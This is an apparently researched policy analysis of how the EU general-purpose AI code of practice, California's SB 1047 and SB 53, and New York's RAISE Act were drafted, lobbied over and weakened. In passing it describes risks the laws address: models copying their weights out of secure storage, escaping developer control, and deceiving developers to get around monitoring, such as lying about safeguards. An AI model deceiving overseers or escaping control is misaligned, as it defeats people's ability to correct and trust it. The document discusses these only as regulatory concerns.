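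Civil society lost the fight over the list of systemic risks. The second draft required every provider to assess the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, of large-scale manipulation, of large-scale illegal discrimination, and of losing human oversight of a model. In confidential papers for member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that assessing discrimination be optional. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl saw these papers, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes. The third draft made the change, and the final text kept it. The chairs may have had their own legal reasons, but the fact that they made the exact change the companies had requested is good evidence that the companies had influence.

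The second draft committed providers to consider other risks, such as privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The third draft listed these only for "potential consideration". After protests from civil society, the final text says providers "will draw upon" a list of examples when they look for further risks. The list includes all of these risks and discrimination. But a provider has to act on such a risk only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Civil society regained roughly what the third draft had removed, but discrimination did not return to the mandatory list.

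Loss of control stayed on that list throughout. This was not clearly a win for the safety researchers among the chairs, because a recital in the Act already named problems of control among the risks to watch. But the same recital also named harmful bias and discrimination, which the chairs demoted, so the law alone does not explain why they kept loss of control.

Incident reporting became stricter. Respondents had generally liked the commitment but found it unclear. Under the final text, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must keep the records for five years, up from 12 months in the second draft. The chairs probably took most of these deadlines from the Act, which already set limits of two, ten and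 15 days for incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying itself out of secure storage, looks like their own addition.

Publication requirements got weaker at each stage. Providers complained that publishing a report on each model was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, so the second draft let them remove commercially sensitive details. The third required only summaries. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), the final version also exempted models that are no riskier than earlier ones. But the AI Office still gets the complete framework within five business days of its approval, so the changes reduced the public's access to information much more than the regulator's.

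The chairs also gave up numerical targets. One possible indicator in the second draft was that companies would publish updated frameworks within 15 working days of sending them to the AI Office. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has no such indicators.

A 2024 RAND report defined levels of security for protecting model weights, and the third draft of the code required companies to meet at least the third level, which is meant to stop well-resourced criminals. According to Freshfields, the final text mentions this standard only as an optional reference and lets each company set its own security goal. But the glossary still describes the outside attackers that companies should worry about as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. RAND's report describes the attackers for the third level in almost the same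 words.

The final text also weakened whistleblower protections. Soder and Prović write that it refers only to the existing EU directive, which probably does not cover employees in the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

In a closing statement, the chairs asked the Commission for measures they could not write into the code themselves: a channel for AI whistleblowers, a review of the code about every two years, and a safety unit of 100 people in the AI Office. They had assumed that the strictest duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold, so they also urged the Commission to update it.

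### Too heavy for the companies, too weak for their critics

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobby paper, while Google and Microsoft argued that it went beyond the Act and would stifle innovation. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code.

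The most bitter fight was over copyright. A nonprofit representative told the two campaign groups that resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright. The third draft replaced several copyright commitments with "reasonable efforts", which the groups took as a sign that the companies were winning. But according to Freshfields, the final text turned much of this softer language back into firm commitments. An investigation published in April 2025, before the final text, concluded that the companies had successfully weakened the code. That conclusion is too strong for the copyright chapter.

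The groups' account of access has held up better. They found that companies had repeated workshops with the chairs, and that US companies made up nearly half of those invited. Most other participants attended large online meetings where they could not speak freely or use a chat. They submitted questions beforehand and voted for the ones they wanted answered, but sources said officials sometimes avoided controversial ones. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible, according to one participant. Nonprofits often had only one or two people to follow the whole process, and Reporters Without Borders withdrew from it.

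In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission had already explained that it held separate workshops for these companies because the code was mainly addressed to them. This is a reasonable argument for consulting them closely, since they know what they can implement, but it doesn't explain why others could not see what they said. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the Commission promised to share the workshop minutes with all participants, but the investigators' sources said this had not happened. The Commission had not answered the investigators' questions by the time they published.

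Unlike outsiders who thought the arrangement was unfair, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said it could be seen as a compromise, because the Commission also invited civil society, which the Act did not require.

The last stage was less defensible. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and were the only ones to see the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. Oueslati worked for The Future Society, a nonprofit that took part in the drafting, so he had an interest in the matter but also knew the process well.

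The campaign groups also objected to the consultants supporting the AI Office. One, Wavestone, had helped sell Microsoft's AI assistant to French companies and won a Microsoft partner award. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management they consulted said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants reportedly summarized comments for the drafters, which gave them a chance to bias the text, but nobody has identified a clause that changed because of them.

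Complaints about the code's substance peaked in March 2025, when members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act wrote to the Commission that the drafts were rewriting the law, which they called "dangerous, undemocratic", as ANSA reported in *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Soon afterwards, a group of civil society organizations and academics protested that the third draft had made it voluntary to address risks to fundamental rights and children. They disputed three arguments for the change in their letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*.

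The chairs had explained that they wanted to make compliance easy by building on frameworks that many companies already used. The letter replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal seriously with human rights or child abuse material, so a code based on them would have the same gap.

A second argument was that discrimination and abuse arise mostly in finished products, so the companies that build those products should handle them. The letter's signatories replied that training and fine-tuning also affect these risks. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which signed the letter, made a similar point by comparing general-purpose models to car engines. She said regulators set safety standards for an engine once instead of certifying every car that contains it.

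The third argument was that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while much weaker models can produce abusive images or biased decisions. The letter pointed out that the same definition expressly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. The chairs' reading is easier to defend for abusive images, which anyone can make with a small model, than for discrimination by a model that thousands of companies rely on.

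This episode supports the complaint that developers accept rules on catastrophe more readily than rules on discrimination, but it lends less support to the charge that safety organizations neglect other people's problems. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on risks from advanced AI, signed the letter, and the known requests to demote discrimination came from companies.

In their closing statement, the chairs wrote that they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but that the chapter was still the best framework of its kind in the world. Some of their critics came to support the result, at least in public. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and his co-chair Michael McNamara described the final code as timely and practical.

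### Who signed

Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the AI Act, but they must find another way to show that they comply. Signing saves companies work, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The companies still had leverage over the drafters. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials judged the code by how many large American companies would sign it, which let those companies demand changes by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if they refused to sign. The Commission could have made the code generally valid across the EU without their signatures, but doing so would have meant open conflict with the companies and probably with the US government.

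On August 1, 2025, the Commission announced 26 signatories. Kroet (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI among them. Anthropic also signed, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose home governments had tried to replace the rules with self-regulation less than two years earlier.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but objected to the copyright provisions and thought other parts would harm innovation. Outside experts had written the chapter that xAI accepted, and it contains most of what safety organizations wanted, including external evaluation. For this company at least, rules on catastrophic risk were easier to accept than rules on copyright.

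Meta refused to sign the code, but its refusal did not stop it. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". A forum post, *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*, quotes more of his statement, in which he complained that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went far beyond the Act. Meta had said in February that it would not sign, five months before the final text existed, so a late concession on a particular clause was unlikely to win it over.

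The number of signatories has since fallen. In April 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies, not counting xAI. By September the Commission listed 21, with eight names gone and one added, and gave no reason for the changes. The missing companies are small firms such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, and every frontier developer that had signed was still listed. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were still absent.

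## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

Outside experts wrote the EU code themselves, but in California outside organizations needed a legislator to carry their proposals and a governor to sign them. They failed in 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's much weaker SB 53. Committee staff analyzed SB 53 in detail several times as it changed, so readers can trace many of its clauses from the first version to the last.

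### What SB 1047 would have required

The sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and it would have made their developers responsible for preventing disasters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from July 2025, summarizes the main duties:

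- Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against attackers and be able to shut it down completely.
- Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- An outside auditor would check whether the developer complied. A new state Board of Frontier Models would set audit standards and update the definition of a covered model.
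- Operators of computing clusters had to check whether customers planned to train such a model.

The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and begun planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. If a model killed or injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent danger to the public, its developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense. Every covered model cost over $100 million to train, so those caps would have been at least $10 million and $30 million.

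Most large developers fought the bill. KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* names Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the opponents who lobbied against AI legislation in Sacramento that year, and reports that OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist there in the spring. Anthropic asked for amendments in July 2024. After Wiener made many of them, it wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

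Venture capital firms, trade groups, members of Congress and San Francisco's mayor also opposed SB 1047. According to Pluribus News, a Senate analysis listed more than three times as many opponents as supporters. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi complained that lobbyists and exaggerated claims had pushed Wiener to narrow the definition of a covered model. The Senate still gave the bill final approval on August 29, 2024.

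### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialized model could be just as dangerous, while the bill would put strict rules on even the most basic uses of a large one. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought the state might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote. These statements made it harder for him to veto a second bill, especially one that met his demand for evidence.

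Newsom also argued against the bill by citing the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the expert approach he preferred. Outside researchers, though not the ones who sponsored the bill, had helped staff the institute.

### The experts' report

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, Chayes and Cuéllar to lead a working group on frontier models. The group published a draft for comment in March 2025. The final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues, followed on June 17.

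The experts did not endorse any bill. They called their approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies would manage the risks of their own models but would have to reveal enough for others to check. They argued partly from history. Tobacco companies concealed their knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer, and energy companies had internal simulations of the harm their products might do. In both cases, the public would have benefited from knowing earlier.

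Their main recommendations were:

- Developers should disclose how they assess and reduce risks, including the results of tests before release.
- Third parties should assess the risks too, because developers don't fully understand their own technology and outsiders have no commercial ties to them.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to.
- The law should consider protecting whistleblowers who reveal a danger even when the company has broken no law.
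- Lawmakers should be able to update the criteria for covered models easily. They should use training compute only as a first filter, if at all, and be wary of criteria based on the size of the developer.

### How the July amendments used the report

SB 53 was halfway through the legislature when the report came out. Wiener had introduced it on January 7, and in the spring it contained only whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, both carried over from SB 1047. The Secure AI Project had replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors and their allies argued that AI researchers would probably be the first to notice a danger, but that confidentiality agreements might stop them from reporting it. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting channels. No one filed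 opposition with the committee in time, and the full Senate passed this version 37–0 on May 28.

Three weeks after the report, Wiener made SB 53 much broader. His press release of July 9, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, says the new provisions draw on the experts' recommendations. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public could also report incidents. The whistleblower clauses now covered violations of the bill as well as dangers, and from 2027 the Attorney General could update the definition of a covered developer.

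The amendments followed the report closely on everything except third-party assessment. Developers had to say whether and how they used outside assessors but did not have to use any. The Assembly privacy committee's staff noticed the gap, and on July 16 Wiener accepted a requirement for annual independent audits. The audits would start only in 2030 because there were still few qualified auditors.

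He agreed to several other changes at the same hearing. Developers would have to disclose the capability thresholds they used to judge danger, and whether they could shut a model down. They would have 24 hours to warn the authorities of an imminent threat to life. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

The committee also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. In its analysis, the committee noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned this figure in a proposal for transparency rules, published on July 7. The revenue threshold is one of the few clauses that the record links directly to a frontier developer, and it went against the experts' advice about criteria based on company size.

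### What the bill lost before the final vote

In late August, Wiener said he was negotiating with opponents in the tech industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which deliberates on such bills in secret, approved a weaker version on August 29. More amendments followed on September 5.

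The privacy committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated September 11, lists the changes since July and says they were meant "to address opposition concerns". LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows no later amendments, so this analysis describes the law Newsom signed. The last column of the table compares the changes with a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups.

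| Provision | After the July 16 hearing | Signed law | What the trade groups had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | They wrote before the committee added audits |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 for a minor violation, $1 million for a knowing and dangerous one, $10 million if repeated | $1 million for any violation, depending on severity | Milder enforcement, with no figure |
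| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million, with lighter duties below that | No threshold based on company size |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Not to count contractors as employees |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state | Less public detail in general |
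| Report on each new model | Results, and the reasoning behind the release | Summaries, which can be part of an existing model card | Almost exactly this |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | Less power for the Attorney General |
| Reportable incidents | Include any theft of model weights, and a model's first crossing of a danger threshold | Theft counts only if someone dies or is hurt; thresholds removed | Clearer and narrower definitions |
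| False statements about risk | Banned if materially false | Allowed if made reasonably and in good faith | A ban only on intentional or reckless statements |
| Exclusions from catastrophic risk | None listed | Information available elsewhere, lawful federal activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Similar exclusions |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Not addressed | Barred | No request in the letter |

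The change to the reports on new models is the best evidence that the industry got what it asked for. The trade groups had proposed that developers rely on the model cards they already publish, with a high-level summary of their tests and any third-party role, and the signed law allows almost exactly that. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, also says that disclosures were made less detailed partly at the industry's request.

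In their letter, the trade groups objected to calling contractors employees but suggested a separate category of "covered person" that would include both. The legislature went further and left contractors out of the final text. The committee's staff pointed out that hired testers and auditors therefore have no protection under the act, even though they may be the only people outside the company who have examined an unreleased model.

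The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million was smaller than it sounds, because the $10 million cap in the bill's July version applied only to a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation. For minor violations, the cap rose. Under the July version, a developer that published a document late would have had 30 days to correct a first mistake, and would then have owed at most $10,000. The signed law has a single cap of $1 million and no such grace period, which the trade groups complained about in September.

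They also lost on company size. They argued that a small developer can build a dangerous model, citing DeepSeek as an example. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million reduced the number of companies with heavy duties but made this problem worse.

The change to incident reporting may matter more than the penalty. The July text would have required a developer to tell the state within 15 days if criminals stole the weights of a frontier model. The signed law requires a report only once the theft has led to death or injury, when a warning is much less useful.

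Some changes may have been made for practical reasons, such as cost. The July text required incident reports to go to the Attorney General, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeats an estimate that the justice department would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, which it could not absorb. The signed law sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

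The public record shows what the trade groups wanted and what they got, but little of the bargaining, so it is still unclear who insisted on what. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Less than a week after the final vote, Wiener said he could not remember many of the details. The Public Press also reported that a committee later released letters from dozens of organizations but withheld its communications with Wiener and his staff.

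The industry was also becoming a bigger political threat at the time. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year. Meta had just launched a political committee in California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were backing Leading the Future. All this came before the September 5 amendments, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused them.

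### Anthropic's endorsement and the final votes

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last amendments. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) describes it as the first large AI company to do so. By then an early version of the bill had passed the Senate, and the bill had cleared three Assembly committees. The endorsement can't explain that progress, though it may have helped with the governor.

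In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic wrote that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress acted. It liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It repeated its argument that a law would stop companies from cutting back on disclosure. But it said that it and many of its competitors already followed the practices the bill required, which implies that the law would change little at first for companies like Anthropic.

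No other frontier developer appears on the list of supporters. OpenAI had signaled that it opposed California's approach, without naming the bill. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, openly opposed the bill. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the September amendments real improvements but remained opposed unless the legislature amended it further.

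The September list of registered positions on SB 53 has more than 50 supporters and nine opponents, whereas in 2024 SB 1047's opponents had outnumbered its supporters by more than three to one. SB 53's supporters included AI safety groups, the state's labor federation, the service workers' union SEIU, parents' groups and the University of California. They did not necessarily have more power than the opponents, a few of which represented most of the industry.

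The Assembly passed SB 53 59–7 on September 12, 2025, and the Senate agreed to the amended version 29–8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes him saying the law balanced protecting communities with letting the AI industry thrive.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 does not explain very well why he signed SB 53. He had criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, and SB 53 does the same, with a revenue threshold added. The trade groups quoted his veto message when they opposed SB 53. The more important difference is probably that SB 53 requires much less of developers. They don't have to prevent harm, hold back a dangerous model or accept new liability.

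### What the signed law requires

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above the 10^26 threshold. It puts most of the duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

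A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses third parties, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. If it assesses internal use, it must send the state a summary, normally every three months.

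SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company has to explain, for instance, how it approaches third-party assessment, but can decide how much of it to do. Once the company has published a framework, it can be fined for not following it. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable for as long as the company keeps it in the framework.

All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not retaliate against the employees the law protects.

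If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if no one is injured. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from before the signing, calls this the first such requirement in the world and gives the example of a model that lies about how well its safeguards against helping with weapons are working.

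The public will learn about incidents mainly from anonymized yearly summaries, which the Office of Emergency Services must produce starting in 2027. CalCompute is still only a plan, and even the planning depends on funding from the legislature.

### How much the sponsors can claim

The timing gives the sponsors a fairly good claim to credit. SB 1047 contained safety protocols, audits, whistleblower protection and CalCompute in 2024, well before the experts reported, and the July version of SB 53 kept its term "safety and security protocol". But Anthropic had published its first safety framework in 2023, so the sponsors were early to propose making an existing practice a legal duty. Academic work was another source, as the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that parts of the required protocol mirrored Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they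 disclose.

Official credit for SB 53 is split between its sponsors and the governor's experts. Before the vote, the sponsors gave the experts most of the credit, writing that their report "forms the foundation for SB 53". They had a good tactical reason to do so, since Newsom would have found it awkward to veto his own experts' advice. After he signed the bill, Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, described the law as the end of a campaign it had helped lead. Neither statement is reliable evidence of what the group contributed.

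SB 53 kept SB 1047's written safety protocols, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, all in weaker forms. The sponsors lost the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the audits, the state board, the customer checks and the liability provisions. But the real alternative after the veto was no law, and compared with that they gained enforceable frameworks and incident reports.

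Encode says it bargained hard to keep the clauses on internal use. Trade groups were still calling the three-monthly summaries unnecessary in September, and the duty survived without its public part, which fits Revanur's account. But the experts had also recommended oversight of internal use, so Encode probably helped defend the idea rather than originating it. Economic Security California Action has a similar claim to credit for CalCompute, which it emphasized more than the other two sponsors did. The Secure AI Project's contribution is harder to distinguish because the group appears mostly in joint letters.

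The case that the bills made a difference is strongest when the two are taken together, because the expert report grew out of the veto of SB 1047. Newsom might have commissioned a similar study anyway, but nothing suggests he was planning one. SB 53 was already in the Assembly when the experts finished in June, so Wiener could add their recommendations within three weeks. Without SB 53, a law based on the report would probably have had to wait until 2026, unless another legislator had rewritten an unrelated bill to include the recommendations.

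## New York: the RAISE Act and its rewriting before signature

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which contained much of what Newsom had vetoed in California the year before. The bill would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and set penalties of up to $30 million. In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with the text of California's SB 53. Ten days later, she and the bill's sponsors agreed on a law that mostly matches SB 53 but is stricter in several places.

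### The bill that passed in June

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and previously worked in the technology industry, so he probably needed less outside help than most legislators would have. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that he gave the leading AI companies a draft about a year before the bill reached the governor, and a second draft in December 2024. He said he wanted a law because companies had not kept the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023.

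In his memo on the bill, quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores initially called for developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. An earlier version of the bill, State Senate bill S. 6953-A, required an annual independent audit and protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who warned of a serious danger. The version that passed, S. 6953-B, dropped both the audit and the whistleblower protections. Bores's office explained that state labor law already provided most of those protections.

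The legislature therefore dropped the audit in the spring of 2025, months before Hochul proposed her changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* mistakenly lists the audit among the duties in the signed act.

The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output until it has similar abilities, if this cost more than $5 million. The duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. They had to:

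- publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions, and show the attorney general a nearly complete copy on request
- keep records of their tests that were detailed enough for others to repeat them
- not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing crimes on its own
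- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

Stolen model weights or a critical failure of a developer's controls counted as an incident if they gave clear evidence that the risk of critical harm had increased, even if no one had been hurt. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except to train or evaluate it, so the ban could have applied to a model that the public never saw. The attorney general could ask a court to order a company to comply, or to fine it up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

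Much of this resembles SB 1047, including the two size criteria, the written protocol, and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. SB 1047 also had counterparts to the audit and whistleblower clauses in the earlier version of New York's bill. Encode and two other outside organizations sponsored SB 1047, so the resemblance is fairly good evidence that their work influenced New York's bill. It doesn't show that they helped Bores write the bill, since anyone can copy a published one.

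### Supporters and opponents

The bill passed the Assembly 119–22 and the Senate 58–1, according to *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a June 2025 post by the blogger thezvi. The post reviews the bill clause by clause and concludes that it was a clear improvement that cost companies very little, but was not sufficient on its own.

There is less public evidence of what particular safety organizations did in New York than in California, where committee staff list a bill's outside sponsors. Transformer mentions support from labor groups, startups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton, and polling in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. The post by thezvi cites the same figure but adds that few voters gave the issue much thought. A governor risks little by disappointing voters who support a bill in a poll but don't otherwise think about it.

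On December 12, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an outside group, published a letter to Hochul from more than 150 New York parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they linked to chatbots and social media. They asked her to sign the bill exactly as the legislature had passed it. The letter probably made the issue more vivid to the governor than a technical brief could have, but it also exaggerated what the bill would do. Its example of a model that companies would have to hold back was one that encourages self-harm in minors, but the ban applied only to mass casualties or enormous damage from weapons or crimes.

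The opponents were better funded and easier to identify. In May, the R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), warned legislative leaders of "unworkable burdens" on developers. In June, the AI Alliance (2025) made a similar complaint on behalf of open-source developers, arguing that nobody can foresee every use of a model. Its members include Meta and IBM (*Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*). After the bill passed, at least three trade groups asked Hochul to veto it: NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

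The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. It also spent over $100,000 on online advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Transformer found that the network's Google ads about the act had appeared more than six million times.

Some of the objections don't fit the text that passed. NetChoice's *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) argued that the bill put liability on developers instead of the people who misuse their models. But under the passed bill, a harm caused by someone else counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the developer could have foreseen and reasonably prevented the misuse. The bill also gave victims no new right to sue. CCIA (2025) objected that the bill would eliminate legal protections developers rely on. This probably refers to a clause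 voiding contracts that shift liability to customers, which was in the earlier version but not the one that passed. NetChoice's First Amendment objection to forced disclosure is more serious, and it applies equally to California's law.

A better objection was that the ban on release was vague. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were "unreasonable". Many laws depend on what is reasonable, but courts usually have earlier cases to guide them, and there were none for frontier models.

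The sponsors answered the charge that the bill was unworkable by pointing to Europe. In August 2025, after most frontier developers had signed the EU code of practice, Gounardes's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), a joint statement with Bores, argued that companies could hardly call similar duties impossible in New York. The European comparison supported the bill's requirements for safety protocols and incident reports better than it supported the ban on release.

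### Chapter amendments

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after both houses have passed it. If she and the legislature's leaders agree, she signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce a second bill to make the changes, which are known as chapter amendments. These can make small corrections or, as with the RAISE Act, replace the bill's text.

The procedure gives a governor a lot of leverage, because sponsors negotiate under the threat of a veto. The RAISE Act's sponsors were also under time pressure, because the legislature passed the bill in June but it did not formally reach Hochul until December. Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year. The sponsors would then have had to start again in January.

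They also had some leverage, because they could refuse her changes. She would then have had to choose between signing the bill as it was and publicly rejecting AI safety rules that had passed the Senate almost unanimously.

### December 9 to 19, 2025

On December 9, Hochul sent the sponsors a marked-up copy of the bill with all of its text crossed out. Two people who had read it told Lapowsky that text from SB 53, with minimal changes, replaced the original (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). One of them described the message as "Take it or leave it."

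By Thursday, December 11, other reporters had the story, and Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirmed it from the document. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws the same day. The parents' letter followed on Friday. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that at first Hochul treated her draft as a final offer and the legislators would not accept it.

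The deadlock ended the following week, when Bores, Gounardes and Hochul negotiated successfully, according to Bores, cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. They reached a deal on Friday, December 19, and Hochul signed the bill that day. The separate counter-offers are not public, but the final terms show the sponsors' main gains: faster incident reports, more detailed safety plans and higher fines for repeat violations.

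It isn't clear why Hochul first demanded a full rewrite and then gave some ground. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her approval memo, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". David Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, instead emphasized money, reporting that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. But Bores had also held one, which Lapowsky reports raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Since she had donors on both sides, the fundraisers alone don't explain the outcome.

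Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. If they are right, Hochul was doing more than passing on the industry's requests, and she may have wanted a text that another Democratic governor had already signed and that companies were preparing to follow. Trump's order may have helped the sponsors, because a veto a week later would have looked like giving in to him.

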